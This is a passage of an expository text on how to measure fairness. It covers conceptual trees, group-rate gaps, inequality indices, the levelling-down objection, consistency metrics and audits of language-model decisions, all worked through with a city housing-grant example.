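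    - Standard: at least four hours, or the full need if it is smaller
  - Further care
    - What: hours received above the minimum
    - Among whom: residents who need more than the minimum
    - Standard: in proportion to their remaining need
  - Waiting
    - What: days from the request to the first visit
    - Among whom: groups that differ in sex, race or age
    - Standard: equal waits for equally urgent requests

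A minimum of care for everyone is presumably necessary, since generous care for some people would not excuse leaving others with none. Care beyond that minimum and waiting times could plausibly compensate for each other.

### A tree for fair procedure

Consistency sounds like most of what a fair procedure requires, but the psychologist Gerald Leventhal and his colleagues Karuza and Fry put it in a longer list in 1980. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, cite the list as an account of what leads people to judge a procedure fair, beginning with consistency and the absence of self-interest. The full tree has six branches:

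- Fair procedure
  - Consistency
    - Across persons: the same rules apply to everyone
    - Over time: the rules don't shift from month to month
  - Bias suppression
    - Officials have no personal stake in the result
    - Officials have not made up their minds beforehand
  - Accuracy: decisions rest on correct information
  - Correctability: people can get a wrong decision changed
  - Representation: the process takes account of the concerns of the people it affects
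  - Ethicality: the methods meet ordinary moral standards, which exclude deception and spying, for example

An office can be consistent and still fail on every other attribute. A court that let no defendant speak would be consistent. Britain's Universal Credit system could apply its monthly rule to every claimant and still make some people's income appear to be double what it was.

In the consistency branch, a separate attribute for consistency between officials would count the same differences twice. A strict official and a lenient one can decide the same case differently, but that difference already shows up as unequal treatment of similar applicants. The comparison between officials is better used to find out why the consistency figure is low.

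Ethicality has the opposite problem, because it covers whatever moral requirements the other branches miss and also overlaps with them in places. For example, a bribe is unethical and also gives an official a personal stake. A builder who cares about privacy should make privacy an attribute and drop the general heading.

Leventhal's criteria describe how people judge procedures, and people can judge wrongly. Applicants might be satisfied with a friendly hearing that had no influence on the decision. So the list is a good way to find attributes a builder has forgotten, but each one still needs a justification from the conception. The list also doesn't settle which criteria are necessary. Accuracy and correctability can partly substitute for each other, because an office that makes very few mistakes has less need of appeals. It is much harder to think of anything that would make up for an official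 having a financial stake in the result.

### When to split and when not to

The two trees assume that distribution and procedure deserve separate treatment. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that anyone can split a concept by inventing a distinction. One could apply "a-justice" to decision processes whose names begin with the letters a to m and "b-justice" to the rest, which would be clear but useless. They propose that a split should follow some regularity in the world, so that describing the two parts separately is no more complicated than describing them together.

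In their view, distributive and procedural justice are separate attributes because how people allocate benefits and harms differs from how they reach decisions. They also say causal and moral responsibility for self-driving car crashes need separate measures, because an engineer may be to blame for a crash without being directly involved in operating the car, and someone whose action caused a crash may be blameless.

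Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's test is less helpful for building a score, as one of their own examples shows. They consider "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" worth keeping as separate concepts because hearts and kidneys have different functions, even though the same creatures have both. A biologist would agree, but someone conducting a census of animals would get the same number twice. For measurement, it is more useful to ask whether a service under comparison can do well on one part and badly on the other. This is clearly possible with distribution and procedure, since system C has the most equal grant rates in the table and the worst record of correcting its mistakes.

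Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also consider a reason to merge the attributes for procedure and outcome. On their reading of Rawls, we must look at outcomes to judge whether a process is just. If a good procedure were simply one that usually produces the right outcomes, measuring outcomes would be enough. They keep the attributes separate because Rawls's account is controversial. A better reason is that a correct verdict does not answer the complaint of a defendant who never got a hearing. Rawls also described cases, such as fair gambling, in which any outcome is just as long as everyone followed a fair procedure. In those cases, only the procedure would need measuring.

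A conception of fairness needs to be broken down further than distribution and procedure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that one might measure procedural fairness in hiring by accuracy, meaning whether the people an employer selects go on to perform well. Accuracy is only one of Leventhal's six criteria for procedural fairness, so a secret hiring algorithm that allowed no appeal would get a perfect score if it picked good workers.

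### The tree for the housing grant

The council's text contains three requirements, one about distribution and two about procedure. The attributes in the original table of the three systems come from these requirements.

| Branch | Attribute | Question | What the question leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Access | Do eligible applicants in equal need have the same chance of a grant, whatever their sex, race or age? | Households that never apply; the number and size of grants |
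| Procedure | Consistency | Do near-identical applications get the same decision? | Whether the decision is right |
| Procedure | Correction | Does the office reverse wrongful refusals on appeal within 30 days? | How many wrongful refusals there are; grants to ineligible households |

For access, the service distributes chances of a grant among eligible applicants, and the standard is equal chances for equal need. The access ratio in the table of systems only roughly measures this, because it compares all eligible applicants in each group. If the worse-served group also has greater need, equal grant rates would still give it too few grants for its need. A better indicator would compare households with the same level of need.

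Access and consistency overlap slightly. When two near-identical households of different races get different decisions, the consistency figure falls and the gap in access may also widen. The city could prevent this overlap by comparing applications only within each group. But a family that was refused the grant while a near-identical neighbour of another race got it would reasonably call that inconsistent, so suppose the city keeps all the pairs and states the overlap when it publishes the score. An office could still do well on consistency and badly on access. If it favoured applicants from certain postcodes, for example, it could treat near-identical applications alike and serve one group much worse.

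Correction combines reversing the refusal with doing so promptly. The 30-day limit makes both necessary, which seems right for a family about to lose its home. The figure also depends on whether households appeal, much as turnout depends on whether citizens vote, which is why Munck and Verkuilen excluded turnout. The city, however, has a reason to count wrongful refusals that nobody appealed, because people often fail to appeal when an office hasn't told them they can.

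The council's text joins the three requirements with "and", so a literal reader would take each to be necessary. The councillors may have meant only that each one counts towards fairness. They will have to say which they meant before anyone combines the figures.

The tree has no attribute for several items on Leventhal's list, including officials' self-interest, applicants' say in how the office works, and privacy. It also leaves out how politely staff treat people, which organisational psychologists often count as a separate kind of fairness. The most serious omission is accuracy. An office that wrongly refuses 10 households and corrects 9 of the refusals scores 0.90 for correction, the same as an office that wrongly refuses 1,000 and corrects 900. The council could add accuracy as a fourth attribute, but its text doesn't mention accuracy, so it would have to amend the conception first.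 Until it does, it should publish the number of grants and the number of wrongful refusals beside the score.

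## Measuring how fairly something is distributed

The council's first attribute, access, concerns who gets the grants. The access ratio is one possible indicator of it, and some equally reasonable ones rank the three systems in the opposite order. Most indicators of distribution are either group gaps or inequality indices. Group gaps compare a rate, such as the approval rate, between groups. Inequality indices, which economists developed for incomes, summarise how unevenly a benefit is spread across a whole population.

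### Four rates to compare

Suppose a job-training scheme gets 100 applications from each of two groups. In group P, 60 applicants are qualified, and the scheme accepts 48 of them and 8 of the 40 who are unqualified. In group Q, 40 are qualified, and the scheme accepts 28 of them and 6 of the 60 who are unqualified. An auditor can compute four rates from these counts.

| Rate | Definition | P | Q | Difference | Ratio (Q ÷ P) |
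|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Accepted ÷ all applicants | 56% | 34% | 22 points | 0.61 |
| True positive rate | Qualified and accepted ÷ all qualified | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 0.88 |
| False positive rate | Unqualified and accepted ÷ all unqualified | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.50 |
| Positive predictive value | Qualified and accepted ÷ all accepted | 86% | 82% | 3 points | 0.96 |

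When the groups have equal rates, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. With more than two groups, the auditor also has to decide how to summarise the gaps.

Choosing which rate to equalize is a moral commitment. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, whatever their recorded qualifications, which is easier to accept if past injustice affected who could become qualified. Equal true positive rates give qualified applicants the same chance in every group, so anyone who adopts this standard has to trust the definition of "qualified".

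Equal false positive rates mean that people who should get a negative decision wrongly get a positive one equally often in every group. This mistake helps an unqualified trainee who gets a place, but harms a defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rates as dangerous. Equal predictive value, Northpointe's standard for COMPAS, means that a positive decision is equally likely to be correct in every group. As in the COMPAS dispute, a system often cannot equalise every rate at once.

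"Equalised odds" means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) suggests that some people find it easier to defend than demographic parity because it appeals to equality of opportunity, while demographic parity may express a wish to compensate for historical discrimination.

The city's access ratio compares true positive rates, with "eligible" in place of "qualified". In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025) use one formula for this kind of ratio and for selection rates, changing only the quantity being averaged. They divide its average in the disadvantaged group by its average in the advantaged group. They kept to one form so that people without technical training could follow it.

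### When the difference and the ratio disagree

In the training scheme, the true and false positive rates each differ by 10 points between groups, but the ratio between groups is 0.88 for the true positive rate and 0.50 for the false positive rate. Which gap looks worse can therefore depend on whether the gaps are measured as differences or ratios.

The choice between a difference and a ratio can also decide whether a system passes. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, reports that researchers tend to accept a difference in selection rates below 10 percentage points and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The 0.8 threshold comes from an American hiring guideline, and Narla calls both figures conventions, not legal standards, for the lending, health and education data in the study. A scarce grant that reaches 10% of one group and 5% of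 another passes the difference test but fails the ratio test. A common grant that reaches 90% and 75% fails the difference test but passes the ratio test.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for ratios because differences understate disparities when the outcome is rare. Halving a group's chance of a grant seems serious even when the chance was small. But a difference more closely reflects the number of people affected. Closing the 15-point gap would give grants to 15 more households in every hundred, while closing the 5-point gap would give them to only five more. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* illustrates the contrast with health risks. If everyone's risk doubles, the difference doubles but the ratio stays the same. Adding the same amount to everyone's risk moves the ratio towards 1 without changing the difference.

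Another weakness of a ratio is that it depends on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. With approval rates of 90% and 75%, the second group gets grants 0.83 times as often as the first, which sounds tolerable, but the city refuses it 2.5 times as often. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) shows how this can reverse a trend. In the United States, 52.7% of white women over 40 and 45.2% of Hispanic women over 40 had mammograms in 1990, and by 1998 the figures were 68.0% and 60.2%. The ratio of the Hispanic rate to the white rate rose from 0.86 to 0.89, so the disparity shrank, but the same ratio for women who did not have mammograms rose from 1.16 to 1.24, so by that measure the disparity grew.

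| Measure of the gap | 1990 | 1998 | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of rates of having a mammogram (white ÷ Hispanic) | 1.17 | 1.13 | Narrower |
| Ratio of rates of not having one (Hispanic ÷ white) | 1.16 | 1.24 | Wider |
| Difference | 7.5 points | 7.8 points | Slightly wider |

Scanlan, a lawyer, argues that this pattern is general. As an outcome becomes rarer, the relative gap between groups in experiencing it tends to grow and the relative gap in avoiding it tends to shrink, even if the causes of one group's disadvantage haven't changed. America's National Center for Health Statistics responded by recommending that all health disparities be measured by the adverse outcome. That makes reports consistent but, as Scanlan objects, it doesn't make the chosen ratio a better guide to the causes. He prefers to estimate how far apart the two groups' underlying distributions are. In his test-score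 example, this requires assuming a normal distribution, which an auditor with only approval rates would find hard to check.

The builder should publish both groups' rates so that readers can compute any version they like. *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends* reports that reviews typically recommend giving absolute and relative measures together, though many studies still give only the relative one. The builder should also specify which direction of the ratio is bad. Two of Narla's models predict loan default, so a ratio above 1 is bad for them. Ratios of low rates need care because small shifts in the rates can change them a lot, as *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) points out.

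For the housing grant, System C has the smallest gap, followed by B and then A, whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. The differences are 32 points for A, 9 for B and 2 for C. The worse-served group's refusal rate is 2.6 times the other group's under A, 1.18 times under B and 1.03 times under C.

### Inequality across a whole population

An inequality index needs no groups, only a list of what each person receives. Call the amounts x₁ to xₙ and their mean μ. The Gini index adds up the gaps between every pair of people:

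G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives a more intuitive reading of the Gini index. If you repeatedly pick two people at random and average the smaller of their two incomes, the Gini index is the percentage by which that average falls below the mean income.

The generalised entropy family has a parameter, α, which the analyst chooses:

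GE(α) = Σᵢ [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1))

The index responds more to very large amounts as α rises and more to very small ones as α falls. The formula doesn't work at α = 1, where the Theil index replaces it.

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, brought these indices into the study of algorithms, where most earlier work offered ways to test whether a system was fair but not to measure how unfair it was. They list properties such an index should have: it should be zero when everyone gets the same amount, fall when some benefit passes from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions, and not depend on the size of the population or on who gets which amount.

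The last property, anonymity, is a moral commitment too. It rules out favouritism in the index, but it also means that the index would stay the same if every black household swapped incomes with a white one. An inequality index alone therefore cannot detect discrimination.

Different indices also give different numbers for the same distribution. *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, which supplies a common notation for fairness measures, uses an example of six households with 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100 thousand euros. It subtracts each inequality index from 1 to get a fairness score. The score is 0.5 with the Gini index and 0.568 with the Theil index, so the paper calls the distribution somewhat fairer under Theil. That comparison means little, because the two indices have different scales. The paper treats the Theil index as running from 0 to 1, but if one of the six households had all the money,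 the index would be about 1.79 and the fairness score would be −0.79.

An index must also be applied to the right amounts. The home-care service had 18 hours a week to divide among three patients who needed 4, 8 and 12 hours. If it gives each patient six hours, the Gini index of hours is 0. If it divides the hours in proportion to need, the index is 0.22. An auditor who judges fairness by need should instead apply the index to each patient's hours received divided by hours needed, which gives 0.24 for the equal division and 0 for the proportional one.

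Mendez and Kampik (2025) present the first version of the metamodel in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*. They call the two standards "equality" and "equity", and count equity as met only if everyone receives at least as much as they need. The 2026 version adds the Australian child care subsidy as a case. Dividing the budget equally among families would give each family about 1,275 Australian dollars a month, while dividing it equally among children would give about 896 for each child. A family with three children would receive more than twice as much under the second division.

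### Inequality aversion as a moral choice

The economist Anthony Atkinson thought that measures of inequality should make their value judgements explicit, and in 1970 he proposed an index that does. (Aaberge (2017) and sixteen co-authors record that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas a year earlier.) Creedy (2019), in *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion*, sets out the method. It begins with the equally distributed equivalent, the amount which, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as the actual distribution:

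xₑ = [(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

The Atkinson index is 1 − xₑ/μ, the proportion by which the equally distributed equivalent, xₑ, falls short of the mean, μ. The equally distributed equivalent is the level that, if everyone had it, would be judged as good as the actual distribution. It depends on a parameter ε, called inequality aversion, which is zero or more. When ε is 1, xₑ is the geometric mean, which for two equal-sized groups is the square root of the product of their rates.

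The parameter ε sets how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone who has less. If one group's grant rate is half another's, an extra percentage point for the first group counts 2^ε times as much as one for the second. At ε = 0 the two count the same, so only the average matters. At ε = 1 the worse-off group's point counts twice as much, and at ε = 2 four times as much. As ε becomes very large, only the lowest rate matters, which is close to Rawls's difference principle.

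Suppose one scheme gives grants to 60% of one group and 30% of another of the same size, while a second scheme gives them to 45% and 40%.

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Equivalent rate, 60% and 30% | Equivalent rate, 45% and 40% | Better scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 42.5% | First |
| 1 | 42.4% | 42.4% | Equal |
| 2 | 40.0% | 42.4% | Second |
| Very large | 30.0% | 40.0% | Second |

The council can't work out which row to use from data about the schemes. It has to decide how much extra a gain for the worse-off group is worth, and defend that decision. Atkinson's paper included a table in which the ranking of countries changed substantially as ε rose. Creedy shows that ε can change the result even in a simple case, where the poorest of eight people drops from 5 to 4 while the next poorest rises from 10 to 15. Inequality falls if ε is below 1.55 and rises if it is above. He recommends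 trying a range of values.

Engineers use welfare functions of the same form under the name "alpha fairness". *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* finds that proportional fairness, the well-known version with ε = 1, often calls for higher selection rates in the protected group than in the rest of the population. Maximizing welfare therefore does not always produce parity between the groups.

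The same change can raise both inequality, as measured by the Atkinson index, and the equivalent amount. In another of Creedy's examples, one person's income rises from 20 to 25 and nobody else's changes. If ε is above 3.9, the index rises because the gain raises the mean by proportionally more than it raises the equivalent amount. The equivalent amount also rises, as it always does when someone gains and nobody loses. It is therefore the better choice for a score meant to reflect how much people get as well as how evenly they get it.

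### Inequality between groups and within them

Unlike the Gini index, entropy indices split exactly into two parts when a population consists of separate groups. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

Speicher and colleagues applied this to an algorithm's decisions. They gave each person a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved favourable one and 0 for an undeserved refusal. They compared two systems deciding on ten people, five of whom deserved the favourable outcome. The first system refused two deserving people and accepted two undeserving ones. The second refused three deserving people and accepted three undeserving ones. With α = 2, the unfairness is 0.2 for the first system and 0.3 for the second.

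The ten people belong to three groups. Under the formula, differences between groups account for only 0.025 of the first system's 0.2, and the other 0.175 is inequality within groups. Closing the group gaps would leave seven-eighths of the unfairness in place if nothing else changed, and total unfairness may well rise. Speicher and colleagues proved that if the system with the least total unfairness doesn't also have the smallest between-group part, then minimising the between-group part alone raises the total. In tests on income and criminal-justice data, they found that existing methods for closing group gaps could have this effect.

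The choice of benefit numbers is also a moral one. A borrower who goes on to default has a benefit of 2 here, and so counts among the luckiest people in the population.

The between-group part also depends on group size. In one example from Speicher and colleagues, group A makes up 70% of the population and group B 30%. One system has false positive rates of 80% for A and 60% for B, and another has 60% for A and 80% for B. The difference between the two rates is 20 points in both systems, but the between-group part is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The second system therefore counts as fairer, although its error rate is higher for the smaller group. Speicher and colleagues regard this sensitivity to group size as an advantage, but it could easily be a fault in a score meant to protect minorities.

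The split is less useful for the housing grant. If a grant counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the groups are of equal size, total inequality with α = 2 is 0.28 under A, 0.60 under B and 0.78 under C. The between-group parts are 0.031, 0.005 and 0.0003. Nearly all the inequality lies within groups because households cannot share a grant. For an all-or-nothing benefit, the total depends only on the overall grant rate, so it measures how scarce grants are, not how fairly the office allocates them.

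### The levelling-down objection

The indicators for access are of two kinds. This table again assumes that the two groups are equal in size, and the indices compare their grant rates.

| Indicator | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access ratio | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.95 | C |
| Gini index | 0.125 | 0.049 | 0.013 | C |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.0003 | C |
| Equally distributed equivalent, ε = 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.39 | A |
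| Rate for the worse-served group | 48% | 41% | 38% | A |

The first three measure only how evenly chances are distributed, while the other two also depend on how good the chances are. Raising ε would not change the order of A, B and C under the equally distributed equivalent, because A gives both groups better rates than B does, and B gives both better rates than C.

Suppose the city keeps system A but cuts the better-served group's rate from 80% to 48%. The access ratio becomes a perfect 1, but with 1,000 eligible households in each group, 320 lose their grants and none gains one. If the city instead shared A's grants equally, both groups would have a rate of 64%. The access ratio would also be 1, but 160 more households in the worse-served group would get grants. Unlike the access ratio, the equally distributed equivalent distinguishes the two changes. It falls from 0.62 to 0.48 after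 the cut but rises from 0.62 to 0.64 after the sharing.

The levelling-down objection in philosophy is that, if equality is good in itself, making people equal by leaving some worse off and nobody better off is an improvement in at least one respect, which many find absurd. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of a government that achieves perfect equality in public housing by abolishing it. They accuse computer scientists of "strict egalitarianism by default". Developers act as if only equality matters because they measure only gaps, though few have argued for that view.

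Mittelstadt and colleagues also explain how software comes to level down. A parity rule doesn't set the common rate, so accepting everyone and accepting no one both satisfy it. Developers then usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing the model's least certain decisions closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy, and this means refusing some people in the better-served group and accepting some in the other. When Mittelstadt's team ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, parity between men and women came partly from fewer favourable decisions for men, which readers could not tell from a report giving only the gap.

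They show that a developer can instead raise women's rate to the level that the parity rule produced and leave men's rate alone. But their data came from an income-prediction task, where there was no limit on favourable predictions. Similarly, in cancer screening, missing more tumours in white patients does not help black patients. A city with a fixed number of grants, however, may have to take some from one group to give them to another. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes levelling down that scarcity requires from levelling down that a fairness method adds.

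The problem also occurs outside experiments. A legal settlement required Meta to even out who saw certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the differences the settlement measured but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. Nothing in the settlement's metrics prevented this.

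### The egalitarian reply

Most egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several. On this view, the cut to 48% makes the grants fairer even though it makes the city worse overall. An indicator of equality should improve when equality does, but it shouldn't be used to judge the whole system. Critics of egalitarianism deny that the cut is an improvement even in fairness, since they don't see how something can be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.

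Egalitarians can also dispute that levelling down benefits nobody. People in the worse-served group may resent a city that treats them as second-class, and equal rates would sometimes remove that grievance. But levelling down can also express contempt. Mittelstadt and colleagues recall that Jackson, Mississippi, closed its swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them. Black and white residents both lost access, but the closure clearly showed no respect for Black residents. In Benton County, Oregon, by contrast, officials suspended all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents understood this temporary suspension as support.

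A stronger reply is that some advantages harm other people. If both groups compete for the same flats, extra grants for one may push up the other's rents. Cutting the 80% rate could then help the worse-served group even if its own rate stayed at 48%. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this kind of argument for some scarce goods, such as university places, but not for medical accuracy, because one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from another.

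These replies give good reasons to measure equality, but they don't justify giving system A full marks for access after a cut that saved money without housing anyone.

One remedy, proposed by Mittelstadt and colleagues, is to set a minimum rate for every group, so that a developer gains nothing by lowering any group's rate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines equality with a baseline for each group, below which its results may not fall. The minimum has to apply to the rates themselves because, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out, an auditor who checks only that equal shares of each group are above some threshold could approve a change that lowered the share in every group.

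### Choosing an indicator for access

A's lead on the last two indicators may come partly from giving out more grants. With 1,000 eligible households in each group, A gives them 1,280 grants and C only 780. If the city can afford 1,280, C is wasting money or giving it to ineligible households. If the city can afford only 780, A could not keep its rates. If A gave out 780 grants at the same ratio of 0.60, about 49% of one group and 29% of the other would receive them, and the worse-served group would do better under C. The council should therefore ask what each system would do with the same budget before it compares levels.

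The council's conception of fairness requires equal chances and leaves the number of grants to the budget. The access ratio fits this conception, whereas the equally distributed equivalent would make the score depend on the number of grants. Suppose the council keeps the ratio and publishes both groups' rates beside it.

It could also amend the text to require a minimum rate for every group. If the minimum were 40%, system C would fail, since its worse-served group has a rate of 38%. A and B would pass, and B would rank first on access because it has the better ratio.

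## Measuring how fairly decisions are made

The council's other two attributes, consistency and correction, concern how the office reaches its decisions. Grant rates don't measure either, so an auditor has to compare individual cases, repeat decisions, and find out what happens to people after a refusal.

### Comparing each case with its neighbours

A common measure of consistency comes from Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. For each applicant, the auditor finds the k applicants with the most similar records and compares that applicant's decision with their average. In its corrected form, the formula is

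consistency = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |ŷₙ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ|

N is the number of applicants, ŷ is 1 for a grant and 0 for a refusal, and j runs over the k nearest neighbours of applicant n. If the office refuses a household but gives grants to four of its five nearest neighbours, the household's value is 0 and its neighbours' average is 0.8, so the gap is 0.8. The score is 1 minus the average gap across all applicants.

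Zemel and colleagues originally printed the formula with 1/k outside the bars, which compares each decision with the neighbours' total instead of their average. With five neighbours, an office that gave everyone a grant would score 0.2, and one that refused everyone would score 1. *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) points out the mistake. AIF360, a fairness toolkit for programmers, now gives the corrected formula, but its older documentation repeats the original, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know which version produced them.

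The average can also hide serious cases, a criticism that *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) credits to Waller and colleagues. With 1,000 applicants and five neighbours each, a score of 0.98 could mean that 100 households each differ from one neighbour, or that 20 households got the opposite decision from all five of their neighbours, which would give them a much stronger complaint. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) calculates a separate score for each person and gives closer neighbours more weight. The city could use these scores to choose which files to reopen.

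The city's own measure, the share of near-identical pairs that receive the same decision, is simpler. Both measures depend on how common grants are. If an office gave out grants at random with probability p, two applicants would get the same decision p² + (1 − p)² of the time. That is 50% when half of applicants get grants, but 82% when a tenth do. An office that refuses nearly everyone will therefore look consistent no matter how it decides, so the auditor should publish the agreement rate expected by chance beside the score.

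### Changing only the name

In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits an application twice, changing only a protected characteristic or something that signals it, such as the applicant's name. *HALF* (2025) used résumés to run this test on several language models. The share of decisions that changed, called the flip rate, ranged from 9.1% for Claude 4 to 37% for a small LLaMA model.

A flip rate measures instability. As *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) points out, a flip may correct a wrong decision or introduce one. The rate also doesn't show which group the flips favour. If five pairs in a hundred flip in favour of white applicants and five in favour of black applicants, the flip rate is 10% but the average gap between the groups is zero. An auditor needs both figures, and also the rate at which the model changes its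 answer when the application stays the same.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran one of the larger fairness tests of current models. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. To check that the test could detect bias, they planted disparities of known size in some of the data. The test recovered the larger ones well, finding 0.48 where they had planted 0.50. But in lending and triage rankings, it could have missed a bias as large as the one that prompted the study.

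The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The models favoured whoever came first in a list, and this effect was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect on the same rankings, though the difference was within the margin of error. When the applications in a list differed only in the name or only in a hobby, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked, they usually identified the request as a test of bias. Such an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model treats real applicants, who differ in many ways at once.

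*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found no significant average effect from giving Indian résumés surnames associated with different castes, but some individual gaps were large. One model scored "Pooja Nadar" at 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 78 on the same résumé, and another model scored the surname from a protected caste category higher by a similar margin. Some large gaps will appear by chance among thousands of scores, so these pairs don't prove discrimination, though the lower-scoring applicant would still want an explanation.

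A test should also include changes that ought to affect the decision, because a model that ignores qualifications can pass a test that changes only the name. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score one model gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked the same model for a yes or no, it shortlisted every version every time.

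### Which cases count as alike

Both methods require someone to decide which applications are alike. Suppose an auditor finds 100 pairs of households with the same income, rent and family size. In 60 pairs, both households live in the same district and get the same decision. In the other 40, the households live in different districts, and 24 of these pairs get different decisions. If district is a legitimate reason to treat households differently, only the 60 pairs are alike and consistency is 1.00. If it isn't, all 100 pairs are alike and consistency is 0.76.

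The original account of individual fairness, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, had the same gap. It requires that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where d is the distance between two people in the respects that matter, and D is the distance between their chances of each outcome. If two college applicants are only 0.01 apart but have chances of admission of 0.9 and 0.7, the system treats them unfairly, because 0.2 is more than 0.01. Dwork and colleagues assumed that someone would supply d. Zemel and colleagues remarked that this partly reduces the problem of fairness to that of finding a fair distance function.

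*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) shows how much the moral judgements behind individual fairness depend on the choice of d. One university's system favours white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each system can satisfy the inequality with a suitable d, so explaining why the first is worse requires a separate judgement about when race may count.

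Some researchers try to learn the distance d between cases by asking people which cases seem alike. Fleisher objects that averaging many answers removes random error but leaves any bias that the respondents share. He also doubts that a single distance always exists. A council might be unable to rank a family in a damp flat against one facing eviction, and still be unable to after the first family has waited another week. If the two needs were exactly equal, the extra week would have put the first family ahead. A points system can produce a ranking, but the council will then have chosen for itself how much each need counts against the other.

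The auditor still decides what to hold fixed in matched pairs, even though they look more objective because only one thing changes. An auditor who changes the name but keeps the postcode treats the postcode as a neutral fact about the applicant, even where discrimination has shaped where people live. Names also suggest social class, as Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge.

Another kind of test compares how a model reaches its decisions about different groups. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) uses the GPF_FAE metric, which matches similar people from two groups and estimates how much each piece of information contributed to the model's decisions about them. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the model's reasoning is for the two groups. This could expose a model that reaches similar decisions for different reasons. But the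 result depends on a judgement of who is similar, and a model that applied the same bad reasoning to everyone would still score well.

### Asking the same question twice

A repeated-run test avoids the problem of similarity because it compares an application with itself. Ordinary software gives the same answer each time, but a language model may not, even at "temperature 0", the setting meant to remove randomness from its choice of words.

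Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models who should win in each of 500 American appeal cases on which the judges had split, and ran each question 20 times per model. They defined stability as the share of runs that gave the most common answer, so a 14 to 6 split gives 70%. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

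A model that grants an application 70% of the time has a stability of 70%, but two people who submit identical applications will get different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Twenty runs can miss rare changes. If a model gives a different answer in one run out of a hundred on average, there is about an 82% chance that all 20 runs will give the same answer.

Those models date from 2024, and some newer ones are much more consistent. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran each of 1,273 questions three times. Agreement across the runs ranged from 92.3% to 100%, and four models never changed an answer. Models still vary on longer tasks. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models regraded bar-exam answers at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement,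 Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 0.877.

Totals can hide this kind of variation. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort 1,131 research records twice. The model kept 493 records the first time and 509 the second, but its decisions on 94 of the 1,131 (8.3%) changed between runs. If these were housing applications, the grant rate would look stable, but the outcome for 94 households would depend on which run the office used.

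Human officials vary too, but an auditor can't easily give them the same case twice without their noticing. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead matched similar bail cases from a set of 22,361 decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Magistrates made the same decision in similar cases of their own 76% of the time, but agreed with one another only about 55% of the time. Manchanda and colleagues call 55% close to random guessing, which is true if both results are equally common. In the full set, however, magistrates granted release without cash bail in 17.5% of cases, and random decisions at that rate would agree 71% of the time. The right baseline for chance agreement depends on which cases were matched.

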